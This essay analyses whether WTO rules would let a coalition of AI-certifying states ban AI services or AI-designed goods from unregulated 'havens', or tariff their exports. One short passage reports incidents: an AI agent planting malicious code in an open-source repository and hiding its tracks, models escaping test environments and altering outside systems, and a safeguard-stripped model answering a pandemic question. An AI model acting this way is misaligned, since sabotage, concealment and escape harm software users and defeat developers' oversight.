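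The United States repeated at the WTO's General Council in October 2026 that changing the most-favoured-nation rule is one of its priorities for reform, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). But an amendment to Article I or II of GATT takes effect only once every member has accepted it, and a haven in the WTO could refuse, so for now penalty C depends entirely on the exceptions.

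### How the wording of a ban changes the claim

Penalty B is harder to judge because a government could write it in several ways. Article XI prohibits members from banning or limiting imports by any means other than duties, taxes and charges, with narrow exceptions that mostly concern farm goods. If customs officers turn the haven's pumps away at the border, the haven has to prove little else to establish a breach of Article XI.

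The Coalition state would rather argue under Article III:4, the national treatment rule for laws on the sale and use of goods. That rule permits a ban that treats foreign goods no worse than like domestic ones. An official note to Article III also lets a state enforce such a law at the border if the same law applies to domestic goods. The state therefore has a reason to aim the ban at a method of designing pumps instead of at imports.

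| Wording of the ban | Main problem under GATT | The Coalition state's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| No pumps from uncertified states | Articles XI and I | Almost none outside the exceptions |
| No imported pumps designed with uncertified AI | Article XI, and probably Article I | The haven can still sell pumps designed without its AI |
| No sale of any pump designed with uncertified AI, wherever made | Articles III:4 and I, if a panel accepts it as a domestic law | Local factories that use the haven's model lose their market too |

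The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose fits the second row. A state that also banned sales could argue that its measure fits the third. This broader ban is easier to defend, but it still distinguishes AI by country, and it would force the Coalition's own manufacturers to stop using the haven's model. It would also block pumps made with the model at a factory in a certified state, so the Coalition might face a dispute with one of its own members.

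### Two identical pumps

Trade lawyers call the way a good was made its process and production method. Some methods leave a trace in the product, such as pesticide residue on fruit, but others do not. A tin of tuna, for example, is the same whether or not catching the fish killed dolphins. Governments have argued for decades about whether GATT lets them treat goods differently because of a method that leaves no trace.

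Designing the pump with AI is a clear example of such a method. A factory in the haven asks the model for a more efficient shape for the impeller, the bladed wheel that moves the water, and then casts the wheel in ordinary steel. An engineer elsewhere could have drawn the same shape by hand. Under the usual tests of likeness, the two wheels could differ only in customer preference, and a pump buyer has little reason to care who drew the blades.

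In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body let a health hazard count against likeness, but that hazard was in the asbestos fibres, whereas any danger from the haven's model is not in the steel. The Coalition's objection is also further removed from the product than an objection to a fishing method, because it concerns how a developer trained the tool that the factory used. The result would be the same for a drug molecule as for the impeller, since the pill contains the same atoms whichever system proposed the molecule.

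A GATT panel took the strictest view of such rules in 1991. The United States had banned Mexican yellowfin tuna because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins, and defended the ban as a domestic law enforced at the border. The panel answered that rules about catching tuna do not affect tuna as a product, so Article III did not apply and the ban breached Article XI. On that reasoning, even the third wording in the table fails. But GATT members never adopted the report, so it has little legal weight. A Coalition state could also point out that Article III:4 covers all laws "affecting" the sale of goods, with no reference to physical differences.

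*EC – Seal Products* (2014) is better authority. The European Union had banned seal products, with exceptions that depended on who hunted the seal and why. As Conconi and Voon (2015) recount, the ban was judged under Articles I and III, as a Coalition state would want for its own measure, but it still failed. An exception for Inuit hunts breached Article I by favouring Greenland over Canada and Norway, and an exception for small hunts meant to manage marine resources breached Article III:4. Both breaches require like products, so sealskins from commercial and Inuit hunts must have counted as like, even though the difference mattered a great deal to the European public.

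The Appellate Body also applied to Articles I and III:4 the test it later used for services in the Argentine case. Worse conditions of competition are enough for a breach, and the government's reasons matter only under an exception. The Coalition state would do best to dispute that its ban worsens those conditions. A pump factory can switch to a certified model more easily than a fishing fleet can change its boats and nets, and if most of the haven's factories could switch cheaply, the ban might hardly change how their pumps compete. That depends on evidence about prices and quality, and on whether a factory could prove which model it had used. A small manufacturer that could not document its design history would lose the market even if it had switched.

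Penalty B probably breaches GATT when the product carries no trace of the AI. A general exception could still justify the penalty, because the Appellate Body accepted in *US – Shrimp* that an import rule about production methods can in principle qualify for one.

### A pump with the model inside

The Coalition has a better case if the pump has a controller that runs a copy of the haven's model and decides when to open a valve, because the model is then part of the good. Inspectors can look for it and test its behaviour, and a fault in it could flood a building. If tests showed that it failed dangerously, a panel might well find that the pump was not "like" one with a safe controller, much as the Appellate Body distinguished asbestos from safer fibres.

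In the running example, however, nobody has found a fault. If two controllers pass the same tests, it would be hard to call them unlike merely because only one developer answers to a certified regulator. As with services, the Coalition state could avoid the problem by giving every controller the same tests. But the haven's manufacturers could then stay in the market by fitting a different controller, so the penalty would put less pressure on their government.

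### When is a ban a technical regulation?

The appendix by Trager and colleagues also relies on the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), which covers mandatory technical regulations for goods, voluntary standards, and procedures for checking that products conform to either. The agreement is relevant only to penalty B, because it does not cover services, which rules out penalty A, and a tariff on garments is not a technical regulation.

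A technical regulation is a mandatory document that lays down product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods". IELP Blog's *Product Characteristics and PPMs* (2013) quotes the Appellate Body's examples of product characteristics, including composition, size, shape, hardness and flammability. A rule barring uncertified models from pump controllers fits this definition fairly well, since it regulates what is in the product. France's asbestos ban counted as a technical regulation for a similar reason.

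The impeller is more doubtful. The Coalition does not prescribe the shape of its blades, and a factory could lawfully sell the same wheel if a person had designed it. The seal case shows how a ban of that kind can fall outside the agreement. According to IELP Blog's *The EU Seal Products Measure Is Not a Technical Regulation* (2014), the Appellate Body reasoned that a ban on pure seal products imposes no characteristics on the products themselves. It reversed the panel's finding that the European measure was a technical regulation. The words about related production methods might still have covered the measure, but the Appellate Body could not complete the analysis needed to decide that, according to a WTO summary of the case.

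According to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the definition mentions production methods because a method sometimes affects a product's characteristics, and regulating the method is then more practical. That reasoning covers a rule about how a factory sterilizes syringes, but it does not obviously extend to a rule about how much computation went into an AI model that suggested the shape of a blade.

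Governments already treat some AI rules as TBT matters. da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, describes AI regulations that various countries have notified to the WTO's TBT Committee, but lists whether AI fits the agreement as an unresolved question. Notification is weak evidence that the agreement covers a rule, because a cautious government may notify a rule even if it doubts it has to.

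### What the TBT Agreement would require

The TBT Agreement recognizes national security, human safety and the prevention of deceptive practices as legitimate aims, but it mainly adds duties to those in GATT. *WTO Seal Products Case* describes it as generally harder to comply with than GATT, because it directly requires measures to be necessary and has no general exceptions clause. A Coalition state might therefore prefer to argue that its ban is not a technical regulation.

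Article 2.1 forbids treating imported products less favourably than like products made domestically or in any other country. Article 2.2 forbids regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. Article 2.4 requires members to base their regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the aim.

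*US – Tuna II* (2012) tested all three. The United States set conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" that excluded tuna caught by chasing and encircling dolphins, the method Mexico's fleet used. Mexican tuna could still be sold in the United States, but without a label that many shops and shoppers wanted.

The WTO Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the labelling rules were a technical regulation, and found that they breached Article 2.1. Under that article, unlike the corresponding GATT rules, a government's reasons help determine whether there is a breach in the first place. A regulation may disadvantage foreign goods if the disadvantage comes exclusively from a legitimate and even-handed distinction. The United States lost because its rules were strict about encirclement but much laxer about dolphins killed by other methods in other waters. It tightened the laxer rules and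 won in 2018. A Coalition state that blocked designs from a haven's model while leaving equally large models unsupervised at home would risk losing for the same reason.

The ruling on Article 2.2 was more favourable to the United States. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding of a breach and rejected Mexico's challenge to the legitimacy of one American aim, which was to ensure that the US market did not encourage fleets to harm dolphins. The Coalition could describe its own aim in nearly the same terms, as a refusal to let its customers reward developers who ignore the computing cap. But the United States had only restricted a label, so a mandatory label on goods designed with uncertified AI would be closer to the tuna case than a ban would. The definition of a technical regulation expressly includes labelling rules that apply to a production method.

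Jurisdictional certification is also hard to reconcile with the agreement's rules on checking products. Under Article 5, a member that requires proof of conformity must let foreign suppliers have their products assessed on terms no less favourable than those for suppliers of like goods from anywhere else, in a comparable situation. If a careful manufacturer in the haven asks for its controller to be tested, the Coalition state would have to explain why the lack of a national certificate is enough to reject the product. It could say that the manufacturer's situation is not comparable because no reliable regulator supervises the developer. No ruling has decided whether that argument would be sufficient.

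### Could the certification body issue an international standard?

Standards written by the IAIO, the proposed certification body, would help the Coalition mainly through Article 2.5. If a technical regulation serves one of the aims named in Article 2.2 and follows a relevant international standard, a panel must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The haven can rebut that presumption. More importantly, the presumption does not cover discrimination under Article 2.1. The United States lost the tuna case under that article, and a ban based on lists of countries is most vulnerable to challenge there.

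The IAIO would also have to qualify as an international standardizing body, and *US – Tuna II* shows how a body with limited membership can fail to do so. Mexico relied on a definition of "dolphin-safe" from the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program. States whose vessels fished in the area could join during an initial period, but others needed an invitation, which the existing parties had to approve by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a formality and said that nobody else had asked to join.

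The Appellate Body held that a standard is "international" only if the body behind it is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without discrimination and at every stage of the standard's development. An invitation to join would be a mere formality if it followed automatically once a member expressed interest, but Mexico had not shown that it did. The dolphin programme therefore did not count as an international standardizing body, and the United States had no duty to use its definition.

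This is a problem for the idea of launching the IAIO with a small group of states and admitting others later. If the founders wrote the first standards before outsiders could take part, admitting them afterwards would not cure the defect in those standards. The IAIO would need to let any WTO member join the drafting from the beginning, including states that had no certificate and did not intend to seek one. It might still pass the test if it refused certificates to some of the states taking part.

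Open membership could let havens use their seats to weaken the rules, though they might not have a veto. The TBT Agreement covers documents adopted without consensus, but the Appellate Body left open whether an "international" standard requires consensus. Participation by many countries would also make it easier to show that WTO members recognize the IAIO's work, which is another condition. The IAIO would not need a long record, since a single standard can be enough.

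Even an open IAIO might write documents that do not count as standards under the TBT Agreement, which defines a standard as rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or their related production methods. The IAIO's proposed standards are rules for national AI regulators, and a document on how a ministry should license data centres does not look like a standard for a product such as a pump. The IAIO could write separate specifications for AI inside devices, which would have a better claim to the presumption, but they would barely cover training runs that never lead to a product.

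The haven could also try to use the duty to follow international standards against the Coalition, as Mexico tried to do against the United States. By 2024, da Fonseca Azevedo reports, the International Telecommunication Union had published over 100 AI standards, and a joint committee of two other standards organizations, ISO and IEC, had published 31. If one of them covered pump controllers and was milder than the Coalition's rule, the haven could demand that the Coalition use it. The Coalition would answer that a milder standard is ineffective for its aim. That argument is reasonable if the Coalition's rule is a stricter safety test, but less convincing if the rule excludes a controller that passes every test.

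The appendix is therefore right that some AI rules for goods could be legitimate technical regulations, but it does not show that a country-by-country import ban would be one, or that the IAIO's certificates would bring such a ban within Article 2.5.

### Downloaded weights and the lapsed duty moratorium

Some of a haven's exports are hard to classify as goods or services. A hard drive carrying a model's weights is a good, but no WTO ruling has decided whether goods or services rules apply when a customer downloads the same weights. The WTO's 1998 work programme on electronic commerce gave parts of the subject to both its goods council and its services council and never settled the classification (Jose, 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). India and South Africa have listed software among the goods now delivered digitally. Indonesia went further in 2018 and created a tariff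 heading, with a duty of zero, for software and other digital goods sent electronically. The European Union holds that electronic transmissions can include services, which are not subject to customs duties.

A download of model weights is more likely to count as a service than as a good. It resembles online music distribution, which the Appellate Body dealt with under GATS in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*. But that case was about distribution, and it did not rule out that a digital file can be a good. The haven would have a strong reason to argue that weights are goods, because Article XI would then forbid a ban on downloading them, even in a country that never made a commitment on data processing or any other AI service.

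In 1998, WTO members pledged not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they regularly renewed the pledge. This moratorium lapsed at the end of March 2026, when ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to extend it. The United States wanted nearly five more years, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two. In October, the General Council took no decision on the lapse, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

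A Coalition state can now charge a duty on transmissions from a haven without breaking that pledge. The Washington International Trade Association's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14* notes that the undefined term "electronic transmissions" could cover any incoming file, such as a software download. On the broadest reading, it would also cover the answers that a remote model sends to a subscriber. However, the lapse had less legal than political effect. Jose points out that the moratorium was not part of the agreements that WTO panels enforce, so a haven could not have sued over a breach even while it was in force.

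The moratorium's lapse does not change the rules that panels do enforce. A duty on the haven's files alone would raise the same most-favoured-nation problem as penalty C if the files are goods, and the corresponding problem under GATS if they are services. If a file falls under a tariff heading with a ceiling, GATT Article II still limits the rate. The lapse does not help with penalty A either, because the moratorium covered only duties, not bans on services.

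Some states have also renewed the promise among themselves. Jose reports that 67 members adopted a way to bring an Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect, under which they would permanently give up such duties on one another. By May 2026, Jose adds, a group of 23 had issued a similar joint statement. A Coalition state that had made either promise to a haven would break it by taxing the haven's files. The haven probably could not take that breach to a WTO panel because, as Trade β Blog reports, other members are still blocking the 67-member agreement from becoming part of WTO law.

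Collecting the duty would be difficult in any case. Customs officials would have to decide when a file was imported, where it came from and what it was worth. Developers often give open weights away, and a percentage duty on a free download would raise nothing. A fixed charge per download would avoid that problem, but once somebody reposted the weights on a server inside the Coalition state, later users could download them without importing anything.

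## Could the penalty be defended as protecting life, public order or morals?

A Coalition state whose penalty breaches GATT or GATS can still win under the general exceptions, GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV. It must first show that the penalty serves an aim listed in the article and is necessary for that aim. It must then satisfy the chapeau, which prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail". The defending state bears the burden of proof at both stages, according to the WTO's *Panel Report* (2020) in *US – Tariff Measures*, a case about American tariffs on Chinese goods.

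In the decided cases most like a ban on AI from havens, the government passed the first stage and lost at the second, at least initially. A Coalition state would probably do about as well as those governments did with penalty A, worse with penalty B and much worse with penalty C.

### Which aim could the Coalition invoke?

Both agreements let a state protect public morals and human life or health. Only GATS adds the maintenance of public order, so a state can use that aim to defend penalty A, the ban on AI services, but not the two penalties on goods. Both agreements also excuse measures that secure compliance with laws, though the Appellate Body held in *Mexico – Soft Drinks* that these must be domestic laws.

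Protecting life and health is the most natural defence, since the AI agreement arose from the fear that a badly supervised model could kill people. The haven might object that the Coalition is policing laboratories outside its borders. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), which concerned sea turtles drowned in shrimp nets, the Appellate Body declined to decide whether Article XX has a territorial limit. It found a sufficient link to the United States because the turtles migrated through American waters. A model on a server in the haven can reach computers in the Coalition state, so the link to the Coalition's territory is at least as strong.

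#### Public order and dangers that have not yet happened

A footnote to GATS Article XIV limits the public order defence to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of the fundamental interests of society. Bao (2026), in *Public Policy Defences in the Name of Security*, describes how a panel applied those words to a danger that was still hypothetical. In *EU – Energy Package* (2018), Russia challenged a European rule under which foreign-controlled operators of gas pipelines needed a certificate that they would not endanger the energy supply. The panel asked whether a foreign government could have both a reason to disrupt Europe's supply and a way to make an operator obey, and whether the operator could then do the damage even against its own commercial interest. The panel thought all three were reasonable inferences and accepted that the threat was real.

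The Coalition could similarly argue that a developer in the haven saves money by skipping safety work, that no regulator there would stop it, and that a model trained far above the cap could cause serious harm. The Coalition would need evidence for each step, but under the reasoning in the energy case it would not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

Bao also gives a reason for caution. The panel in the energy case reviewed necessity unusually briefly and deferentially, and the case had an obvious military background, since Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014. India had less success in *India – Solar Cells* (2016), when it invoked energy security to defend a rule that solar developers use Indian-made cells. It relied on a different exception, for products in short supply, and the Appellate Body refused to assume that imports were unreliable just because they were imports. Bao concludes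 that panels are more permissive when a security claim is closer to traditional defence. If that is right, a Coalition would find it easier to justify penalizing a military rival than a small, friendly state with equally careless laboratories, which makes little sense as AI safety policy.

#### Morals, and the Inflation Reduction Act ruling

Panels understand public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong, and they largely let governments define those standards. They have accepted concerns about underage gambling, pornography, animal welfare, money laundering and even the digital divide. They could plausibly also accept the belief that nobody should build a machine that might kill thousands of people unless others can check it.

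But the newest ruling makes this defence harder. In January 2026 a panel upheld China's complaint about tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes clean energy. Projects earned a bonus if they used American steel and enough American components. The United States did not contest the breach and argued only that the bonus protected American morals against Chinese forced labour, theft, coercion and unfair competition.

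*The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu 2026) reports that the panel accepted the norms against forced labour and theft as public morals but not the other two. The panel pointed out that the United States itself was using subsidies and executive orders to seek dominance in energy, semiconductors and AI. It also found that the bonus had little to do with morals. A project that bought Chinese steel still received the basic credit, and even under the strictest threshold, up to 45 percent of its components could come from China. Projects that used steel from allies sharing America's objection to forced labour lost the bonus just as those using Chinese steel did. The panel rejected the defence on this ground, without reaching necessity or the chapeau.

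Two further points in Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* matter for AI. The panel treated domestic prohibitions as initial evidence of a moral norm, but the United States was complaining about a wider range of conduct than its own laws prohibited. The panel also held that concerns a government had labelled as economic or security concerns were not moral ones.

A Coalition state would therefore want to outlaw training above the cap at home before it penalized anyone abroad, and to penalize only what it had outlawed. It would also have to be careful how it explained the law. If ministers promise voters that the ban will keep the national AI industry ahead, the haven's lawyers will quote them against it. Even sincere talk of national security may weaken a morals defence for penalty B, though it may also strengthen a public order defence for penalty A.

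The ruling's authority is limited because an appeal to the non-functioning Appellate Body can keep it from becoming binding, and because it is in slight tension with *EC – Seal Products* (2014). The Appellate Body held in that case that a government may protect some moral interests more strictly than similar ones, so the European Union could act against cruel seal hunts without first reforming its slaughterhouses. Some inconsistency at home is therefore allowed, but the 2026 panel was asking the more basic question of whether the norm existed in the United States at all.

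### How strict is the necessity test?

The Appellate Body has interpreted "necessary" as much closer to "indispensable" than to "merely useful", though a measure need not be indispensable. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, then considers less restrictive alternatives.

In *US – Gambling* (2005), the United States defended its ban on remote gambling as a protection against money laundering, fraud, addiction and gambling by children. The panel accepted those aims but thought the ban unnecessary because the United States had refused to hold talks with Antigua about other solutions. The Appellate Body disagreed, because talks have an uncertain outcome and so can't be compared with a ban. It also held that the complainant, not the defending state, must identify an alternative. The defending state must then show that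 the alternative would protect its people less well than it wants, or is not reasonably available. Antigua had named no alternative except talks, so the Appellate Body found the ban necessary.

A haven would not make the same mistake. It would arrive with a list of alternatives, and safety testing would be at the top.

### What evidence of danger would a panel want?

The Coalition would not need agreement among AI researchers. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body said that a government may act in good faith on a respected minority view among scientists, and that it need not quantify the risk. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), it accepted that the benefits of some measures, such as those against global warming, may take years to appear. Before they do, a state can defend the measure by explaining, with evidence, why it expects the measure to work.

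There is already material for such a case. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, collects several recent incidents:

- An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software repository, then tried to cover its tracks.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test, through a contractor's mistake, and altered another company's internal systems.
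- Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

MacCarthy also reports that a Chinese model with its safeguards removed answered a question from a researcher at the non-profit CivAI about how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic.

These incidents would help the Coalition show that advanced AI can be dangerous. They would do little to show that AI from havens is more dangerous, since Anthropic and Meta are American companies and the United States might well be a founding member of the Coalition. A panel would want comparative evidence. Just Security's August 2026 article *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites US government tests in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

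That is closer to what the Coalition needs, but it raises two problems. The United States had no mandatory safety review for AI models, so stricter American law can hardly explain the difference. The evidence also came from testing individual models, which the haven would propose as an alternative to the ban.

Better evidence would come from the certified states. If their inspectors had repeatedly found, in developers' training records, dangers that tests of the finished models had missed, the Coalition could argue that a haven's models carry the same kinds of danger and that nobody is looking for them.

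### Is penalty A necessary if the Coalition could test each model?

The first two factors favour the Coalition. Trager and colleagues assumed that a panel would treat the aim as important, which seems safe if the Coalition can show a real risk to many lives. Penalty A also contributes something to that aim by keeping the haven's model out of local hospitals and banks and depriving the developer of income. It does not stop the developer from training the model, or the model from attacking a computer in the Coalition state over the internet. But the WTO panel in the tariff case noted that there is no fixed minimum contribution. The panel in the dispute over Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes judged the rule together with the country's other tobacco controls. A Coalition state could present penalty A as one part of a programme that includes limits on its own developers.

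As a complete ban, it does badly on the trade factor, so most of the argument would be about alternatives.

#### The case for testing

The haven could borrow the uniform safety tests that MacCarthy proposes for the American market. MacCarthy would ban any model that failed, and enforcement would extend to the cloud companies that run models and the platforms that distribute their weights. The tests would appeal to a WTO panel because they would admit a haven's safe models and exclude only the dangerous ones.

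The Coalition could hardly say that testing is impractical, because Just Security reports that the United States and Britain assessed Kimi K3 together and published the results within days. The same article argues that restrictions should follow testing, and warns that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

A common objection to testing is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model after it has passed. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. The objection is also weak as an argument for penalty A, because it applies equally to open models from certified states, which penalty A would let in.

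#### The case against relying on tests

The Coalition's better reply is that a test can only find the dangers the tester thinks to look for. A regulator who supervises development can read the training records, question the engineers and learn about accidents that the company never published. Nobody has done this in the haven, so the Coalition's testers would have to guess where to look. The firm could also replace a remote model overnight after the test, and no authority in the haven would require it to tell anyone.

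The US ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky is a partial parallel. The Commerce Department imposed it in June 2024, as Just Security recounts, because Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. The department considered that risk unacceptable however well the software performed. The ban was therefore based on the supplier's legal environment, as penalty A would be. But the department was worried about a power that Russian law gave to the state, whereas an AI haven has merely failed to regulate. The ban is also evidence only of how one government reasons, not of what a WTO panel would accept.

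The Coalition also has a legal argument, because a state may choose its own level of protection, and an alternative that provides less protection does not count. France won the asbestos case partly because it wanted to halt the spread of the health risk altogether. Canada had proposed "controlled use", or safe handling by trained workers, which would have left some of the risk. If the Coalition wants to keep all unsupervised models above the cap off its market, testing cannot achieve that.

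The haven would answer that the Coalition's stated aim is just a description of its ban. Bao shows that panels have considerable freedom in how they describe a measure's purpose. In a case about Brazilian tax breaks for makers of digital television equipment, the panel chose the wider purpose of social inclusion over the immediate one of securing domestic supply. In a case about European limits on palm oil fuel, the panel chose the narrow purpose of limiting emissions from certain changes in land use, although the European Union had asked it to consider climate change and biodiversity as a whole.

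The Coalition faces some difficulty whichever aim it claims for the ban. If the aim is to keep out unsupervised models, a ban obviously contributes to it, but a panel may question how important that aim is in itself. If the aim is to protect people from dangerous AI, its importance is obvious, but testing becomes a serious alternative to a ban.

A careful haven would go further and propose testing combined with inspection. A firm that wanted to sell in the Coalition state would open its training records to foreign auditors, prove that it had stayed below the cap and promise to report any change to the model. That would answer most of the Coalition's objections to testing alone. The Coalition could still argue that these auditors are weaker than a regulator with legal powers, since the firm can withdraw its consent whenever the findings go against it. A panel's decision is hard to predict.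 Penalty A has a fair chance of being found necessary if the haven proposes only testing, and a lower chance if the haven's firms have already offered full inspection and the Coalition has refused.

### Is penalty B necessary when the goods themselves are harmless?

The ban on goods made with a haven's AI cannot rely on the public order defence. The life and health defence is reasonably strong for a pump whose controller contains the model, because a fault could hurt someone. But testing the controller is an obvious alternative to a ban, and a more convincing one than testing a general-purpose model, because the controller performs only a few tasks.

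If an engineer in the haven merely used the model to design a pump, banning the pump could protect life only indirectly, by reducing the developer's income. The factory pays the developer, which trains larger models, and one of those might someday cause a catastrophe. A panel could accept this chain in principle, but it would want to know how much of the developer's income depends on pump exports to the Coalition. The ban would also be harder to defend because it is difficult to enforce, and it would do less to protect life if dishonest factories could keep selling.

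The public morals exception looks more promising here. In *EC – Seal Products*, the European Union defended its ban on seal products by arguing that its citizens did not want to support cruel hunts through their purchases. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, and held that the European Union did not have to identify a specific risk to those morals. The Coalition could say that its citizens do not want their purchases to reward reckless AI development. As a third party in the tariff case, the European Union argued that the moral objection must concern either the content of the goods or how they were made. Penalty B would satisfy even that narrower reading.

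But the seal ban grew out of a long public campaign, and the European Union had plenty of evidence that people cared about the hunts. The Coalition would need similar evidence that people object to pumps designed by unsupervised AI. That may be hard to find, particularly if the same people use such models at work.

Penalty B is also harder to defend because it is so broad. The trade in seal products is small, but if most factories in the haven come to use the haven's models somewhere in their design work, penalty B could cover nearly all of its manufactured exports. The haven could propose a label that tells buyers which AI a manufacturer used, so that consumers who objected could avoid the product. The Coalition would reply that people who don't care would still buy it, which was also a problem with labelling seal products. That reply is fair, but the Coalition would first have to prove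 that the moral objection exists.

### Can a tariff on garments ever be necessary?

The best guide to penalty C is *US – Tariff Measures*. In 2018 the United States put additional duties of 25 percent on about $34 billion of annual imports from China. It then put duties of 10 percent, later raised to 25 percent, on another $200 billion of imports. It accused China of stealing technology and forcing American companies to hand it over, and argued that the duties were necessary to protect American morals.

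The American theory was almost the same as the one behind penalty C. The United States argued that it had to raise the cost of China's practices until they were no longer profitable, because China would not stop before then. On this view, it did not matter whether any particular product was morally tainted. China answered that this reasoning would let a government raise duties on any product, to any level, for as long as it liked.

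The WTO panel accepted that norms against theft and unfair competition could, at least in concept, count as public morals. It acknowledged that a tariff restricts trade less than a ban, although duties on such a wide range of goods still had a significant effect. It declined to decide whether, in general, a government must limit such duties to goods that offend its morals. But it required the United States to explain how duties on these particular products helped to protect those morals.

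The United States could not convince the panel that its duties on Chinese goods protected public morals. American officials had started with products that they said benefited from Chinese industrial policy. They removed those whose loss might disrupt the American economy, then ranked the rest by how little the duties would hurt American consumers. The first list covered 818 tariff categories and included fish products, cosmetics, textiles and paper, which had no clear connection with stolen technology. Importers could ask for exemptions by showing that a duty would cause severe economic harm or that a product was available only from China. The panel could not see how moral concerns had shaped these choices and rejected the defence, as *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim that Tariffs on Chinese Goods* (2021) reports.

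A Coalition could design penalty C more carefully by explaining in advance why it chose garments and flowers, publishing an estimate of how much pressure the tariff would exert, promising to remove the tariff as soon as the haven earned a certificate, and refusing exemptions to its own retailers. This would at least supply the explanation that the panel in the American case found missing. The United States pointed out that China began negotiations after the tariffs took effect, but it also said that China was continuing the disputed practices. A Coalition with good evidence that tariffs had changed a haven's law would be in a stronger position.

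This defence would probably still fail. A tariff on cut flowers can make an AI model safer only by putting pressure on the haven's government, and no WTO tribunal has accepted such a link under the general exceptions. The Appellate Body did say in *US – Shrimp* that measures under Article XX commonly make market access depend on another country's policies, but the product in that case was itself linked to the harm, because the shrimp came from fisheries that were killing turtles. The haven could also easily propose penalty A, which blocks the AI itself, as an alternative. If that is enough to protect the Coalition's people, the tariff is unnecessary. If it isn't enough, because the haven sells little AI to the Coalition, the tariff protects them only by coercing the haven.

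### What does the chapeau demand of a haven list?

The chapeau concerns how a government applies its measure. A Coalition state can begin by arguing that a haven and a certified state are not countries "where the same conditions prevail", because only the certified state supervises its developers. This argument is respectable because the Appellate Body held in the seal case that the relevant conditions are those related to the measure's aim. But it works only if the list reflects actual differences in oversight.

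#### The turtle rulings

*US – Shrimp* is the nearest precedent for a rule that admits goods only from certified jurisdictions. An American law barred shrimp from any country that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. To be certified, a country usually had to require its boats to fit their nets with trapdoors that let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the law. It qualified under the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which has no necessity test, but failed under the chapeau in 1998.

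The Appellate Body objected first to the law's rigidity. American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, without considering whether a different one might suit local conditions. They also barred shrimp caught by boats using turtle excluders if the boats fished in an uncertified country's waters. A careful AI firm in a haven would be in the same position as those boats.

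The United States had also treated exporters unequally. It had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four complainants. Some countries in the Caribbean region had three years to adapt, while the complainants had about four months. A government that applied for a certificate had no formal hearing, received no written reasons and could not appeal.

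The United States kept the law and changed how it applied it. It began to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, let in shrimp from boats with excluders even if their country was not certified, and sought an agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States should have concluded an agreement before it restricted trade. In 2001 the Appellate Body rejected that argument. It held that a serious, good-faith effort to reach an agreement was enough, because otherwise any one country could block the measure by refusing to sign.

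This is the most encouraging precedent for a Coalition, because an import ban based on national certificates survived. It is also consistent with the ruling on talks in *US – Gambling*. The option of negotiating does not defeat a ban at the necessity stage, but a state that negotiates with some countries and ignores others may still fail under the chapeau.

#### The same criteria for everyone

Most of the other defences failed because of unequal treatment. The United States lost the gambling case because its Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The European Union lost the seal case because its exception for Inuit hunts allowed hunting methods that could cause the same suffering, and because it had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exception than Inuit in Canada. Brazil lost the tyre case after it exempted its partners in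 Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, for reasons that had nothing to do with health. Argentina's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions failed before the panel for similar reasons.

*EU – Energy Package* is the closest of these to AI certification. Only foreign-controlled pipeline operators had to pass a security assessment. The panel thought European owners could also have business or family ties that exposed them to foreign pressure. It did not require identical rules for both groups, and Bao infers that even a lighter assessment for European operators might have saved the scheme.

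A Coalition state would therefore have to hold both its own developers and its allies' developers to the cap. Suppose an ally with a large AI company has passed a law but given its regulator no staff. If that ally keeps its certificate while a haven with the same law and an equally unstaffed regulator is listed, the defence will probably fail. The Coalition would still be under considerable political temptation to excuse the ally, because it most needs to keep the members with the largest AI industries.

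"Strong" enforcement, under which a certified state loses its certificate for buying from a haven, would be especially hard to defend because a state with excellent oversight of its own developers could be listed because of its imports. The Coalition would have to show that this rule was needed to stop a haven's AI from arriving indirectly, and that tracing the AI itself would not be enough.

#### Notice and a way off the list

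The turtle rulings suggest that, before the first ban, the certification body should publish its criteria and give every state the same reasonable period to meet them. This matters a good deal for AI because many governments have no binding rules for developers yet, and some have few officials who could write them. If the Coalition helps some governments draft laws and train inspectors, it should offer the others the same help.

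A state that faces listing should receive the evidence against it, a chance to respond, a written decision with reasons and the right to ask for a review. If the evidence comes from intelligence services or reveals a company's secrets, the Coalition could instead share a summary that is specific enough for the state to answer.

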